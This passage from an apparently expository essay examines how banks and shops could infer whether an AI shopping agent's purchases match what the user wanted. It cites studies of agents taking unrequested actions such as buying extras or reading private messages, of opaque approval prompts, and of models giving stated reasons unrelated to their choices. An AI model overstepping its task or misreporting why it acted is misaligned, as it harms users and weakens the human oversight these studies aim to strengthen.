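A shopper may do better than that, since "$25 for a lounge pass" is easier to understand than a line of code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated check passed on to them. A third group first set a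 rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then saw the actions their rules left open. The table shows how often people approved the unrequested actions when asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Automated check first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
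| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Even the group with the highest approval rate refused a third of the unrequested actions, which would be enough to justify the bank's question. The last column is partly inflated, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action got no prompt about it. But few people chose "never", and 114 of the 140 rules in that group were "ask", so people left most of the decisions for later.

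Before the simulated day began, Yan had also asked participants how they would want an agent to handle such actions. In the group with rules, participants who had answered "never" for an action were later prompted to approve it in 56 cases, and they did so in 24. Yan notes that the study can't show why. Some may have stopped paying attention, and others may have changed their minds about something like a lounge pass. Both would have been more likely because no real money was at stake.

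Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly said that they approved commands without examining them and skimmed the agent's summaries. But they also deliberately checked less when the stakes were low, so a quick approval isn't always careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

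### Consent to what the screen showed

If people approve nearly everything, their approval is weak evidence of intent. Suppose customers approve every purchase they want and 86% of those they don't, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers approved. The chance that a flagged purchase is unwanted then falls only from 4.3% before the bank asks to 3.7% after the customer says yes. The bank gains a record of consent, which may protect it in a dispute, but learns little about what the customer wanted.

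Even a user who reads every word of an approval prompt can judge only what it shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt might show a routine-looking command that runs a script whose contents the user can't see. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched to approving everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

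A payment prompt can be just as uninformative. "Pay £115 to the shoe shop?" gives Ana the price and the payee. Her yes, like her signature on a finished basket, doesn't show whether she would have preferred the £70 pair. A better question would be "Your agent chose a £115 pair. A £70 pair also meets your request. Which would you like?" Her answer would show what she chooses when she sees the options. Of the three meanings of "what she wanted", that is the closest to her intent. She would also give this answer before she had any reason to deny wanting the shoes.

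People seem to give more thought to questions with more content. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans probably also need correcting more often, so attention explains only part of the difference.

The better question also has limits. Ana has to do some of the work she delegated. She may form a preference only when she sees both pairs, and her answer would then reflect a wish she didn't have when she gave the instruction. If a seller has falsely told the agent that the £70 pair is out of stock, the question won't include it. Her bank can't ask this question because it doesn't know what else was for sale, so the agent or the shop would have to.

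### Layouts that bring out the goal

An observer that controls the setting can arrange the choices so that the actor's goal shows sooner, without asking anyone anything. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, gave this problem its name and a measure called worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). It is the largest number of steps an efficient actor can take before its goal becomes clear:

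wcd = the length of the longest sequence of steps that begins a cheapest plan for at least two different goals

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn towards either gate, so the wcd is 4. Adding one barrier forces passengers to turn at once, which lowers the wcd to 0. The walk to each gate is no longer than before, because each gate had several equally short routes and the barrier blocks only some.

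A shop's website can work the same way. Suppose shoppers can open "all trail shoes", pick a size, open the list and choose a pair. Someone who wants the cheapest pair and someone who wants the best one take the same first three steps, so the wcd is 3. The site also has "lowest price" and "best performance" links, which lead to the right pair in four steps too. If the shop removes the "all trail shoes" link, both shoppers still need only four steps, but their first click now shows which pair they want.

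The wcd can't always be lowered without making someone's route longer. Keren and colleagues tried their best method on hundreds of test problems, with 30 minutes for each, and found an improvement in 9% to 47% of them, depending on the domain. The definition also assumes that actors never take a wasteful step. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) with people who moved through a small grid. A model that assumed the shortest route predicted 71% of their moves, and a model trained on human play predicted 84%. Layouts designed with the trained model made it easier to infer the goals of 200 new participants. A shop would need a model of how shopping agents actually move through its pages.

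The goal revealed is the agent's, no matter how early it shows. If Ana's agent treats her limit as a budget to use up, it will click "best performance" regardless of what she wanted. The new layout would show how the agent interpreted her instruction, but not whether that interpretation was correct.

### A checkout that asks for the reason

A checkout could record the user's own words. Before accepting an order, it would require the agent to quote the user's requirement that decided its choice. An agent asked for "cheap trail shoes" could quote "cheap" and buy the £70 pair. Ana's agent would have nothing to quote, because "trail shoes under £120" fits both pairs equally well. The checkout could then ask her to choose.

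The rule for interrupting would limit these questions. If the agent has a 50% chance of picking the wrong pair and the mistake would cost her £45, the expected loss is £22.50, well above the £1 cost of asking, so the agent should ask. If the pairs cost £70 and £71, the expected loss from overspending is 50p, so the agent should pick one without asking.

A stated reason would also help in a later dispute. If the agent had chosen the £115 pair because a seller falsely claimed the cheaper one was unavailable, it would give that as its reason. The record would then include the seller's claim, and someone could check it against the shop's stock. AP2's signed mandates don't include this information.

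The main weakness is that language models can give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the instruction, but not that the model based its choice on them. Shops may also not want such a checkout, since it would sometimes send a customer back to a cheaper pair.

### Choosing when to look

*Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) studies an observer that acts to learn someone's goal, but also has other work to do and is penalized for each look. In one simulation, someone walks along a corridor towards one of 21 doors, and the observer has to open the right one. The observer gains 10 points for each step of its own work and loses 2 for each look. It gains 100 for opening the right door when the person is there and loses 100 for a mistake.

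| Observer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sees the person at all times, free of charge | 223.1 |
| Works, and pays to look when it is worthwhile | 205.3 |
| Works and ignores the person | 157.1 |
| Watches for the person and does no work | 68.1 |

The observer that was penalized for each look came within 8% of the one that saw everything. It worked instead of looking for the first few steps, when a look would have revealed little about which door the person was heading for, then checked occasionally. By the same logic, a bank that follows an agent through a holiday booking might ignore the cheap, refundable steps and ask for details just before a large, irreversible payment. But the simulated observer knew how the person would walk to each door, and the bank has no such model of the agent.

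### Making the goal plain through actions

The agent could also help the observer by choosing a legible plan, one whose steps make its goal clear. Persiani and Hellström measured the downsides of doing this. They took ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem, and used a program to generate up to 200 plans for the true goal. Their method then picked the plan that made the goal clearest on average over its steps, with or without a penalty for length.

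| Penalty for length | Legibility, relative to the most efficient plan | Length, relative to the most efficient plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| Small | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| Larger | 1.01 times | About the same |

Without a penalty, some plans were three to six times as long as necessary, because repeating certain actions made the goal look more and more certain. No user would pay for twice as many purchases to make a bank's work easier. The scores also come from a model of an observer, and Persiani and Hellström have not yet tested whether people find these plans clearer.

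An agent can sometimes make its user's intent clearer by changing the order of its steps. In the earlier example, the shoes, the jacket and the train ticket fitted both a walking weekend and a birthday present, but only the weekend needed a room. An agent that booked the room first would make the weekend clear from the start, for the same total price. Reordering can't help when the job is a single purchase.

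### What the user would have to reveal

The most direct way to improve the bank's accuracy is to show it more of the conversation between Ana and her agent. If she had written "get the good ones, my knees are bad", that would settle the dispute about the £115 pair. But the bank would also learn about her knees, and a bank that sells loans and insurance could use that against her.

The conversation may expose other people as well. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve others. An assistant can hold information about people who never agreed to use it, and it can mistake someone else's speech for its user's. Such mistakes also make the log less reliable as evidence, since Ana's brother, rather than Ana, may have said "get the good ones" near her phone.

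Methods for making goals easier to infer can also serve surveillance, as Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) shows that a designer can use the same kind of method to arrange an environment so that goals stay hidden for as long as possible. A shop or platform that makes its customers' goals easier to infer is therefore choosing accuracy over privacy, and the customers may not know this.

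Base rates make routine disclosure hard to justify. If the bank in the earlier example read the conversation behind every flagged purchase, it would read 2,088 conversations, 1,998 of them from people who had wanted what they got. If it waited until a customer disputed a purchase, it would expose far fewer people, and the customer could decide whether the refund was worth the disclosure, but the bank would be too late to stop the payment.

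The bank could also ask for less than the full conversation. Verifiable Intent already lets each party see only the part of a mandate that it needs. A provider could similarly answer a narrow question about a conversation, such as whether the user had expressed a preference between price and quality. As with a provider's tests of its own agent, the bank would want someone independent to check the answer. In Ana's case, the true answer would be no, and her bank would learn as much from that as from the full conversation, without seeing the rest of it.
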